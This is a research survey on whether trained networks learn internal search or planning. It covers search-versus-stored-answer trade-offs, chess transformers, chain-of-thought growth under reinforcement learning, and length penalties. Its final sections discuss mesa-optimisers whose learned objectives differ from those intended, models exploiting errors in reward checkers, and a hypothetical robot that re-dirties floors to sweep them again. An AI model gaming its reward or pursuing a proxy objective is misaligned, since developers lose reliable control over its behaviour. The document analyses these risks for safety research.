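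The budget leaves room for a small search. If assessing a chess position took 1 million of the 5 billion multiply-adds available, the network could assess 5,000 positions in total, with at most 100 in any one step. Its memory could hold about 3,000 positions at 32 bytes each. If each round of search took five steps, the network could complete ten rounds.

Vendrov allows for exceptions. In randomised mazes, for instance, there may be no shortcuts to learn, so a preference for short programs could lead training to favour search. The Sokoban network, which learned to extend and prune routes on varied levels, is close to this case. Evolution is another exception, because a genome is far too small to specify a brain in detail, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

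### General-purpose heuristics and recursion

Two days later, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that Vendrov was thinking of an inefficient kind of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that her calendar is nearly full, looks for a free hour when she'll be going home afterwards, and then picks a shop nearby. Each constraint rules out a large group of plans at once, so she doesn't have to list complete plans and compare them.

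Heuristics make search efficient, but a network that needed new heuristics for every problem would lose the advantage of a short program. Wentworth answers that general methods can produce them. One is relaxation, which ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution as a guide. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which passages to try first. The estimates that guided A* on the road map earlier were also relaxations, since they ignored the roads. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so the same ones can be reused for many goals.

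Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. Each part is a search problem of the same kind, so a network could save space by learning one search procedure that accepts any goal and reusing it for each part.

Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong argument and became substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks. But Vendrov said the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks. NicholasKees and janus explain that a layer in an ordinary transformer can't pass information back to itself, so the network has to learn a separate copy of a procedure for each layer that uses it. This duplication may remove much of the saving in length. Looped transformers avoid the problem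 by reusing their layers.

Wentworth and Vendrov didn't settle whether gradient descent favours short programs. Wentworth argued that a policy that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov argued that networks generalise because training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. If training strongly favoured short descriptions, Vendrov said, researchers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but networks of that kind got much worse when shrunk by more than about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Wentworth's post, replied that a factor of two already means half the directions in weight space are free, and had some mathematics hinting that small weights and short descriptions are nearly equivalent kinds of simplicity.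 Vendrov said such a result would be decisive.

### Selection and control

Part of this disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth uses it for any process that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a plan, however few candidates it considers. A person who solves a problem by analogy after considering a few dozen options is searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly in Vendrov's. The objection that search takes too much computation is strongest against a search that evaluates thousands of candidates. It is weaker against search in Wentworth's sense, although that would still have to fit into the available layers.

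Vendrov's sense is close to what Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls selection. A selection process can try any candidate, evaluate it, and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process has only one path through the world, so every action counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as its target moves. It may even use a formula to predict the target's path, still without comparing alternative courses. A chess program does both, since it compares imagined games to choose its moves in a real one.

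Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser in a way that covers selection but not control. A controller can still be dangerous if it steers competently towards the wrong target. Demski suggests that such a controller might cause serious harm, though not through a deception it had explicitly planned, and adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident.

Control also needs much less serial depth inside the network. A thermostat can respond to thousands of temperature readings in a row, each affected by its earlier actions, using one comparison per reading. The long chain of feedback runs through the room. An agent with a shallow network and no internal search could act in much the same way.

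### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge describes searching and storing answers as two kinds of optimisation, direct and amortised. A direct optimiser works out an answer when a problem arrives, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved problems and then maps each new problem straight to an answer. The learning takes a lot of compute, but its results are reused for all later problems.

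Suppose that searching for an answer takes 1,000 units of compute each time, recalling a stored one takes 1, and learning it takes 50,000. After *n* uses, searching has used 1,000*n* units and storing has used 50,000 + *n*. At 50 uses the totals are 50,000 and 50,050, so searching has still used slightly less. Storing uses less in total from the 51st use, when the totals are 51,000 and 50,051.

A situation that comes up ten times is not worth learning individually, because ten searches take 10,000 units of compute, less than learning its answer would take. A situation that has never come up has no stored answer. But many new situations resemble old ones, so a learned rule can cover them. If a rule takes 50,000 units to learn and gives good answers in 1,000 situations that each occur once, learning and using it takes 51,000 units in total, compared with a million for searching. Search therefore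 has the advantage only in rare situations that no learned rule covers.

With unlimited compute, a direct optimiser would find the best answer to the problem as its model describes it. An amortised optimiser would only match the pattern in its training data more closely, and that pattern may not extend to a new problem. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Wentworth's post, argued that the world puts direct pressure on agents to search, because they often face problems they couldn't have memorised and failure can be fatal.

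Millidge expects advanced AI to combine search and stored answers, with most of the work amortised, but is very uncertain about this. People seem to work that way, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. AlphaGo also combined the two, using its networks to guide its tree search.

### How much search training can replace

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training compute trades off against search compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex by AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of tree search. The networks then played on a 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a network that needed 512 positions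 per move would need about 34 after ten times as much training, and about two after a hundred times as much.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many moves the network will play. Ten times as much training adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the search compute on every move. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of the original search, the extra training reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves.

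Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. The rate at which one replaces the other comes from one small game that the best networks played almost perfectly, so it may differ elsewhere.

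### Chess without explicit search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well such a network can play. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. The roughly 15 billion scores would have taken a single machine 8,864 days to produce. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. It scores each legal move, typically about 30, and plays the best.

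The program reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it hadn't just memorised them. In a tournament, it was about 410 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had taught it. The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela with and without tree search:

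| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's policy network outputs a move directly, while its value network estimates who will win from a position. Tree search added 440 to 480 points to the value network's rating, a large gain, but the networks were already strong without it.

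Ruoss's program sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. If one move led to checkmate in three and another to checkmate in five, both had a predicted score of about 100%, so the program could switch from one plan to another without completing either. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move. Some of the program's rating may therefore depend on a little outside search.

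Ruoss's network may still search internally, since Leela's network has learned some look-ahead. In smaller versions of Ruoss's network with equal numbers of weights, puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Layers beyond the eighth added little, as one would expect if the network either stores most of its knowledge or looks only a few moves ahead. The deeper versions were also narrower, which may have limited their accuracy.

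### Chess networks since 2024

Explicit search still helps the strongest programs. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that looking even one move ahead with a value network remained better than having a network choose a move directly, and tries to close the gap by training a diffusion model to look ahead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better network design made Leela more than 100 points stronger with search on and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. A rating list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) put Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026, both with search. Those ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they can't be compared with the Lichess rating of 2,895.

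In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve how a Chessformer network plays without search. The network had been trained to imitate a tree search, but the move a search visits most isn't always the best one for a player that can't search. They had the network play against itself, with one forward pass per position, and rewarded it for winning. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of checkmates in four it solved rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

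The original network had come close to finding nearly all of the new solutions. In 71% of the puzzles it had failed, the winning move was its second choice, much as in the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied. The extra training improved the ranking of moves that were already likely choices, but recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved even more of them but lost about 260 rating points, which is a reason not to judge playing strength by puzzles alone.

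Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The ratings come from fast online games or from matches against programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slower speeds of classical chess.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested what happens to stored knowledge in unfamiliar positions. They removed all positions with extra pieces, such as a third queen, from the training data and trained a 270-million-weight transformer to name Stockfish's best move directly. They compared its moves with those of a deeper Stockfish search.

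| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Extra pieces | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Up to 15 white knights, plus rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network had learned general rules about how pieces move, but it chose much worse moves on the strangest boards. Some disagreement with Stockfish is harmless, because a side with three queens has many ways to win and most opening positions offer several good moves. On puzzles with extra pieces, where usually only one move works, the network's first-choice accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%, so stored knowledge can still work in unfamiliar positions. But in complete games from shuffled starting positions, Mészáros and colleagues found that the network was weaker than programs that search explicitly.

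### What cheaper search changes

In the break-even example, making search cheaper raises the number of uses at which storing starts to win:

| Cost of one search | Storing wins from |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | the 51st use |
| 100 | the 506th use |
| 10 | the 5,556th use |

Efficient sequential search can produce a difference this large. To find Ann's number among 1,024 with threshold questions, Ben needed 1,023 questions in one round but only 10 in ten rounds. Suppose each question takes one unit of compute. A network with time for ten rounds can search with 10 units, so storing the answer takes less total compute only from the 5,556th use. A network with time for a single round needs 1,023 units per search, so storing takes less from the 49th use. A better sequential method would reduce the compute needed for search only in the first network.

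Even when there are enough rounds for sequential search, its need for fewer questions may not matter inside a forward pass, because extra questions take almost no extra compute as long as they fit into unused width. The reduction matters when sequential search fits in the network but parallel search doesn't.

A chain of thought is closer to the break-even example, because every extra token uses more compute each time the model answers. The model can also write more for a difficult question and less for a familiar one. But if searching and recalling earn the same reward, a lower running cost affects training only if the developer penalises long answers or limits their length.

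Reducing the compute needed for search can also reduce the compute needed to learn stored answers, because developers often use search to produce the training data. Leela's network and Ruoss's transformer both learned this way. Suppose learning an answer takes 50,000 units of compute, including 40,000 for 40 searches at 1,000 each. If each search now takes 100, learning takes only 14,000, and storing the answer uses less total compute than searching from the 142nd use, instead of the 506th if learning still took 50,000.

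## Which architectures and training setups make internal planning likely

The argument that the sequential advantage leads to learned planners has five premises:

1. Many valuable tasks reward search at run time, when a trained system faces a particular problem.
2. Search guided by feedback finds more per unit of compute.
3. Developers and training select for performance per unit of compute.
4. They therefore favour systems with long serial computation and memory.
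5. If such systems learn from outcomes, a planner is easier for them to represent, easier for training to reach and more likely to earn reward than in other systems.

Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. If one were false, training might still produce planners, but the sequential advantage alone wouldn't explain why.

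### Whether valuable tasks need search

Some tasks clearly don't need internal planning, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules produce perfect play. Survival in the wild is at the other extreme. Plants evolved fixed responses, which stayed simple because they had to cover a huge range of situations. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met.

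Companies also want systems that carry out whole tasks, which are longer and more varied than single questions. In the early 2010s, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool that recommends actions for people to take, much as Google Maps recommends routes. The essayist Gwern objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a driver wants to arrive, not to receive good directions. Waiting for people also limits speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, Amdahl's law implies that better software can at most double the speed.

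But a whole task doesn't have to go to one general system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many narrow AI services, each trained on a restricted task, to make mesa-optimisers less likely. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would outcompete agents economically, despite the benefits of agency. Stored answers can also work well, as the chess networks show. Still, the first premise requires only that some valuable tasks are too varied for stored answers. Finding an unfamiliar bug in a large program is probably one of them, so the first premise is the least doubtful of the five.

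### The superset argument

Gwern's case for agents includes a version of the dominance argument. An agent that takes no actions except answering questions is a tool, so the best agent can match the best tool everywhere and beat it wherever actions help. Gwern also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

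"Action" here includes choosing which part of an input to look at, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. In active learning, for instance, a program chooses which examples people label. The problem is like Ann and Ben's guessing game. To locate the boundary between two classes on a line to within a thousandth of its length, the program needs roughly 1,000 labels if the examples are random, but only about 10 if it can choose each example after receiving the previous label.

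Other gains are smaller. An experimenter who concentrates on the quantities that are hardest to estimate saves only a constant factor, though the saving can be 50% or more. A very limited choice is sometimes enough for a large gain. If each customer joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, the longest wait grows much more slowly with the number of queues than if each joins one at random. Looking at three or more queues improves this only by a constant factor.

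These examples support the second premise in cases where feedback is informative, but many don't involve a planner inside a network. A developer can program the rule that chooses the next training example, and attention lets a network select parts of its input without adding many serial steps. Gwern acknowledges that adaptive systems are harder to build, may need far more compute to train, and can need either more or less data.

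A trained model may also use feedback poorly. *Re^2* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem from a reasoning model and found that longer answers were less often correct. In most incorrect answers, the first fifth already made a correct ending much less likely. The model rarely recovered from a bad start, so a fresh attempt had a better chance. Learning when to start again could restore some of the advantage, as it does for search programs with heavy-tailed running times.

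### What training selects for

The third premise assumes that developers and training select for the same thing. Developers pay for compute, but training selects only for reward, so compute use affects what training selects for only if the developer limits it or penalizes it in the reward.

This makes the third premise less accurate but doesn't necessarily weaken the conclusion. When training doesn't penalize extra steps, it can favour search even if search is inefficient.

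In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang tested an agent that received a small penalty for each search step. The agent explored a programmed search tree, but it learned which branch to examine next and when to stop. Its task was to pack the most valuable combination of nine items into a bag with a weight limit, and the best packing earned a reward of 1.

When the charge rose from 0.0001 to 0.002, the average search fell from 7.9 steps to 3.0. At both levels, the agent earned more after charges than the best agent with a fixed search length. In another version of the task, where an optimal packing earned a bonus of 1, the agent used about seven steps at every charge from zero to 0.004 because a better answer was worth the extra search. But training doesn't always find the best amount of search. At a charge of 0.008, the agent cut its search to 3.8 steps and earned 1.21, while a fixed nine-step search earned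 1.60.

Wang's results broadly fit Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that penalizing running time would discourage search, but also show that search can persist despite the penalty when it brings enough reward.

### Chains of thought grow under reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the output followed the required format, so it did not directly favour long reasoning. The chains of thought still grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

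At first, answers could be at most 32,768 tokens long. After 8,200 training steps, the researchers doubled this limit, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Some of the jump may have come from answers that the old limit had cut off, but that would also mean the extra length was useful.

Part of the growth may have a less interesting cause. DeepSeek used a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each receives an advantage,

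*A* = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each incorrect one about −0.58.

The standard method then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that this biases training to discourage long mistakes less than short ones and to favour short answers among correct ones. For example, an incorrect answer of 1,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens receives 0.000058. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, incorrect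 answers stopped getting longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the bias to the division by length.

The bias can explain why wrong answers got longer, but not why accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the added reasoning probably helped, although accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the chains had stayed the same length.

Chains also grow on problems that a model can already solve. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of training. All the answers to such a question get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and they have no direct effect on training, but they still got longer. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard questions, which suggests that a habit useful on hard problems had spread to easy ones.

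Longer chains often accompany better results on new tasks. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) compares six training methods. The method that lengthened answers the most (by 60%) also had the largest accuracy gain on new tasks (4.2 percentage points). The two that shortened answers, by 2% and 7%, lost 0.8 and 1.5 points. This is a correlation across only six methods, so it doesn't show that longer answers caused the gains.

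Outcome training doesn't always lengthen reasoning either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened answers to audio questions almost to zero length, because the model could earn the reward without reasoning in text. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the growth by rewarding length directly, which made answers much longer but hardly changed accuracy. Outcome training therefore seems to lengthen reasoning when the task rewards it and the model can already use the extra steps, but length alone is poor evidence of search.

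### What length penalties do

Developers can discourage long chains by penalizing length in the reward. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a correct answer added 1 to the reward and each token subtracted 0.005. A model with a billion weights shortened its answers to school mathematics problems from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens on average, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward after the penalty still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the penalty was so large that leaving out useful steps increased the reward.

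More selective methods do better. Wu and colleagues intervene only when every answer in a group is correct, which leaves hard problems unaffected. They truncate any answer that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, then score it again. If truncation removes the final result, the answer counts as incorrect, so training discourages such long answers.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tests several penalties under the same conditions. One of them grows with the model's success rate on a problem, so it falls mainly on easy problems. The table gives AIME 2024 results for this penalty and for Wu and colleagues' method.

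| Method and model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty on easier problems, 4 billion weights | over 12,000 without it, 6,600 with it | 19.5% without, 24.7% with |
| Cutting off outliers, 1.5 billion weights | 15,498 before, 5,151 after | 30.0% before, 52.2% after |
| Cutting off outliers, 32 billion weights | 10,299 before, 4,151 after | 72.4% before, 73.2% after |
| The same, with a 4,000-token limit in training | 10,299 before, 2,622 after | 72.4% before, 65.3% after |

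The gain in the second row is not all due to shortening, because the model also received more training. Another model with the same starting point reached 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, using 9,430 tokens. In the last row, the stricter limit also removed useful reasoning.

In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was often highest at an intermediate chain length. Longer chains made a model's most common answer correct on more problems but also made individual answers vary more. A user who asks once may therefore do better with a moderate chain, while one who can take a vote over many answers benefits from longer ones.

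*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the form of the penalty matters. Applying the same fixed penalty to every step badly reduced accuracy on AIME problems, whereas a selective penalty cut the average chain from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens without reducing accuracy. So penalties remove unnecessary text, but models trained with the better ones still write thousands of tokens on hard problems.

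### Latency favours parallel work

A penalty on the time a user waits favours parallel branches over a single chain, while a penalty on tokens is the same for both. Suppose a model explores three approaches of 4,000 tokens each. It uses 12,000 tokens either way, but the single chain takes 12,000 serial steps and the parallel branches take 4,000.

*Parason* (2026) trains a language model with a latency penalty based on the longest chain of tokens that must be generated one after another. It also rewards the model for dividing a problem into parts and trying several approaches at once, so the model can reduce latency without giving up search.

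Moonshot, another Chinese company, applied a similar idea to agents in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The time a single agent takes grows in proportion to the number of steps, which Moonshot considered unacceptable for large tasks. It used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, a model that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The reward included a bonus for running agents in parallel, because orchestrators otherwise tended to revert to using one. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that a later version needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer serial steps than a single agent on large searches. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 was the only commercial system it surveyed whose developer had disclosed training an orchestrator this way.

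This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, since developers who want fast results may choose width over depth. Whether they can depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team at equal compute, in 260 configurations. The best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, and 9.2% higher on web browsing. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

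Part of the loss comes from communication, because team members have to summarise their histories in messages, which also use up the budget, whereas a single agent has its whole history available. Teams also tended to lose once a single agent could solve more than 45% of a task. The researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of new configurations.

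The fourth premise therefore holds best for tasks that nobody knows how to divide. Each agent in a team may still write a long chain of thought, so parallel work can reduce the serial depth a task requires without eliminating it.

### The 2019 conditions

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues listed several conditions that affect whether training produces a mesa-optimiser. Five of them bear directly on the fifth premise:

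- Task variety: search can work out a separate answer to each new problem, so varied tasks favour it.
- Reachability: gradient descent changes a network a little at a time, so it needs a path to the planner along which performance keeps roughly improving. Half of a search procedure may be useless.
- Capacity, which Hubinger and colleagues call "algorithmic range" in the blog version: the network has to be able to represent a search procedure. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can't.
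- Statefulness: memory lets a network store intermediate results and continue computing past a single output.
- Hard-coded optimisation: if developers program a search themselves, the network has less to gain from learning one.

A language model that reasons at length and is rewarded for its final answer meets these conditions well. It trains on varied problems, uses the text it has written as memory, and usually has no search procedure programmed into it.

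Pretraining may also solve much of the reachability problem. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. All the base models they tested could also find some correct answers within eight attempts, which gave training something to reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made existing behaviors more frequent and more effective, rather than building a search from nothing. But these behaviors aren't proof of useful search, and R1-Zero's answers that included self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

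Hidden-state recurrence can give a model enough computation to plan internally, but training must also be able to teach the model to use it. A looped model can run many steps before each token, yet *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to improve such models with reinforcement learning failed. It attributes the failures to connecting the reward directly only to the output of the last loop, and instead spreads the reward over all the loops. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses looping, so large developers may have solved this problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trains a latent reasoning model to decide when to stop, then uses length penalties to reduce the number of hidden steps.

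### Seven setups compared

The table applies these distinctions to common designs. "Programmed" means that people wrote the search procedure, even if a trained network supplies the scores.

| Setup | Where feedback enters | Search procedure | Can people read its steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forward pass | From one layer to the next | Learned, if there is one | No, researchers have to analyse activations |
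| Network with programmed tree search | Each result guides the choice of the next position | Programmed | Yes, except for how the network scores positions |
| Best-of-N with a scorer | Only at the end, when the scorer chooses | Programmed, though each sample may contain a learned search | The samples and scores, if the samples are text |
| Recurrent network under reinforcement learning | Through memory and the results of actions | Learned, if there is one | No |
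| Language model rewarded for final answers after a long chain of thought | Each token affects the next | Learned | Mostly, but the text may leave out or misstate reasoning |
| Hidden-state recurrence | Hidden vectors return to the network | Learned, if there is one | No |
| Team of agents | Through messages and returned results | Programmed or learned | The messages, and each agent's text |

Developers can benefit from search without a learned planner by using programmed tree search or best-of-N. However, tree search needs a way to predict the result of each action, and best-of-N needs a good scorer. Both are available in chess. Nobody can write down the full tree of actions for running a business, which leaves more for a network to learn. Dynamic Thinker falls between programmed search and a learned planner, because its tree is programmed but it learns how to explore the tree.

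Recurrent networks, hidden-state recurrence and chains of thought all allow far more serial steps than a plain forward pass, but only chains of thought let developers check at least some of those steps by reading them.

### Clean search or a mixture of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* objects to the idea that a network contains a distinct search procedure. It compares a forward pass to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits formed through years of slower calculation. Like Vendrov, the essay expects networks to learn a mixture of heuristics, because this makes better use of their limited layers. It predicts that networks trained on mazes or packing problems won't rediscover the standard algorithms, and that a language model will use different mechanisms for chess and Go.

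Later evidence is mixed. The transformers trained on graphs learned a general algorithm, but it differs from ordinary step-by-step search. Leela's network seems to combine general look-ahead with special patterns. One commenter on the essay cites a 2022 experiment in which a 12-layer transformer fitted small neural networks to examples in its prompt about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't run 5,000 such steps in sequence, so the transformer must have used a shorter method.

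The essay's main argument is about networks with little recurrence, and the essay says that more recurrence would reopen the question. A chain of thought reuses the same layers for every token, so the argument is stronger against planning within a forward pass than against planning in a long chain. Even in a long chain, the planning may be a mixture of heuristics, which could still be effective.

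### From a planner to a mesa-optimiser

A planner that pursues whatever goal a user gives it isn't yet a mesa-optimiser with a different objective. If someone gives a route planner a new destination, it finds a new route, and it has no destination of its own. To get from the five premises to the problem that worries safety researchers, three more claims have to be true:

- The network has a lasting objective of its own, beyond the goals in its instructions.
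- Training leaves that objective different from the one the developers intended.
- The difference changes what the system does in situations that matter.

Karnofsky challenges the first claim with his description of tools. A program can score possible actions and display the best one without wanting anything, so he considers it a mistake to say such a program has drives. Gwern replies that a capable tool might still discover dangerous methods while planning how to reach its answer. Those methods would be harmful even if the tool had no lasting objective, so the absence of a mesa-optimiser doesn't guarantee safety.

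There is little direct evidence on the first claim for large language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. The visible growth of its reasoning doesn't show whether the model has an objective of its own.

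For the second claim, Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects a network by its outputs, and different objectives can produce the same outputs. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that tries to press the button and one that tries to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can. If the reward is for light, it arrives ten seconds after the press, and this delay shows that the light is being rewarded. But both systems earn the same reward, so training does not favor the one that tries to light the lamp.

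A language model rewarded for correct answers has a similar ambiguity, because giving a correct answer and giving one that the checker accepts earn the same reward as long as the checker makes no mistakes. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for R1-Zero partly because models trained at large scale had learned to exploit errors in neural reward models. Such behaviour shows that a reward can favour the wrong actions, but it does not show that the model has a separate objective, because a model can learn to exploit errors as a habit.

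Proxy goals can also save computation. Humans want food and avoid pain, and these goals usually helped our ancestors reproduce. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children 20 years later. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may likewise give a network simple proxy goals, so that it doesn't have to derive them from the training objective each time.

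This makes a penalty on running time what they call a "double-edged sword". It discourages search, but if a planner develops anyway, the penalty favours one whose proxy objective is quick to evaluate. Length penalties on chains of thought might have both effects, though none of the experiments above measured a model's objectives.

Whether the third claim is true depends on what happens after training. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well as long as it cannot make a floor dirty again. If it can, it may tip the dust back out to sweep it up again. A difference between the learned and intended objectives can also be harmless, as with the Sokoban network's preference for routes that connect quickly. Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory predicts when a mesa-optimiser's objective will differ from the intended one.

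Developers could make a learned planner less useful by writing the search procedure themselves. If they also trained a model to predict the intended reward and gave its predictions to that search, they would know which part of the system contains the objective. The predictions could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.
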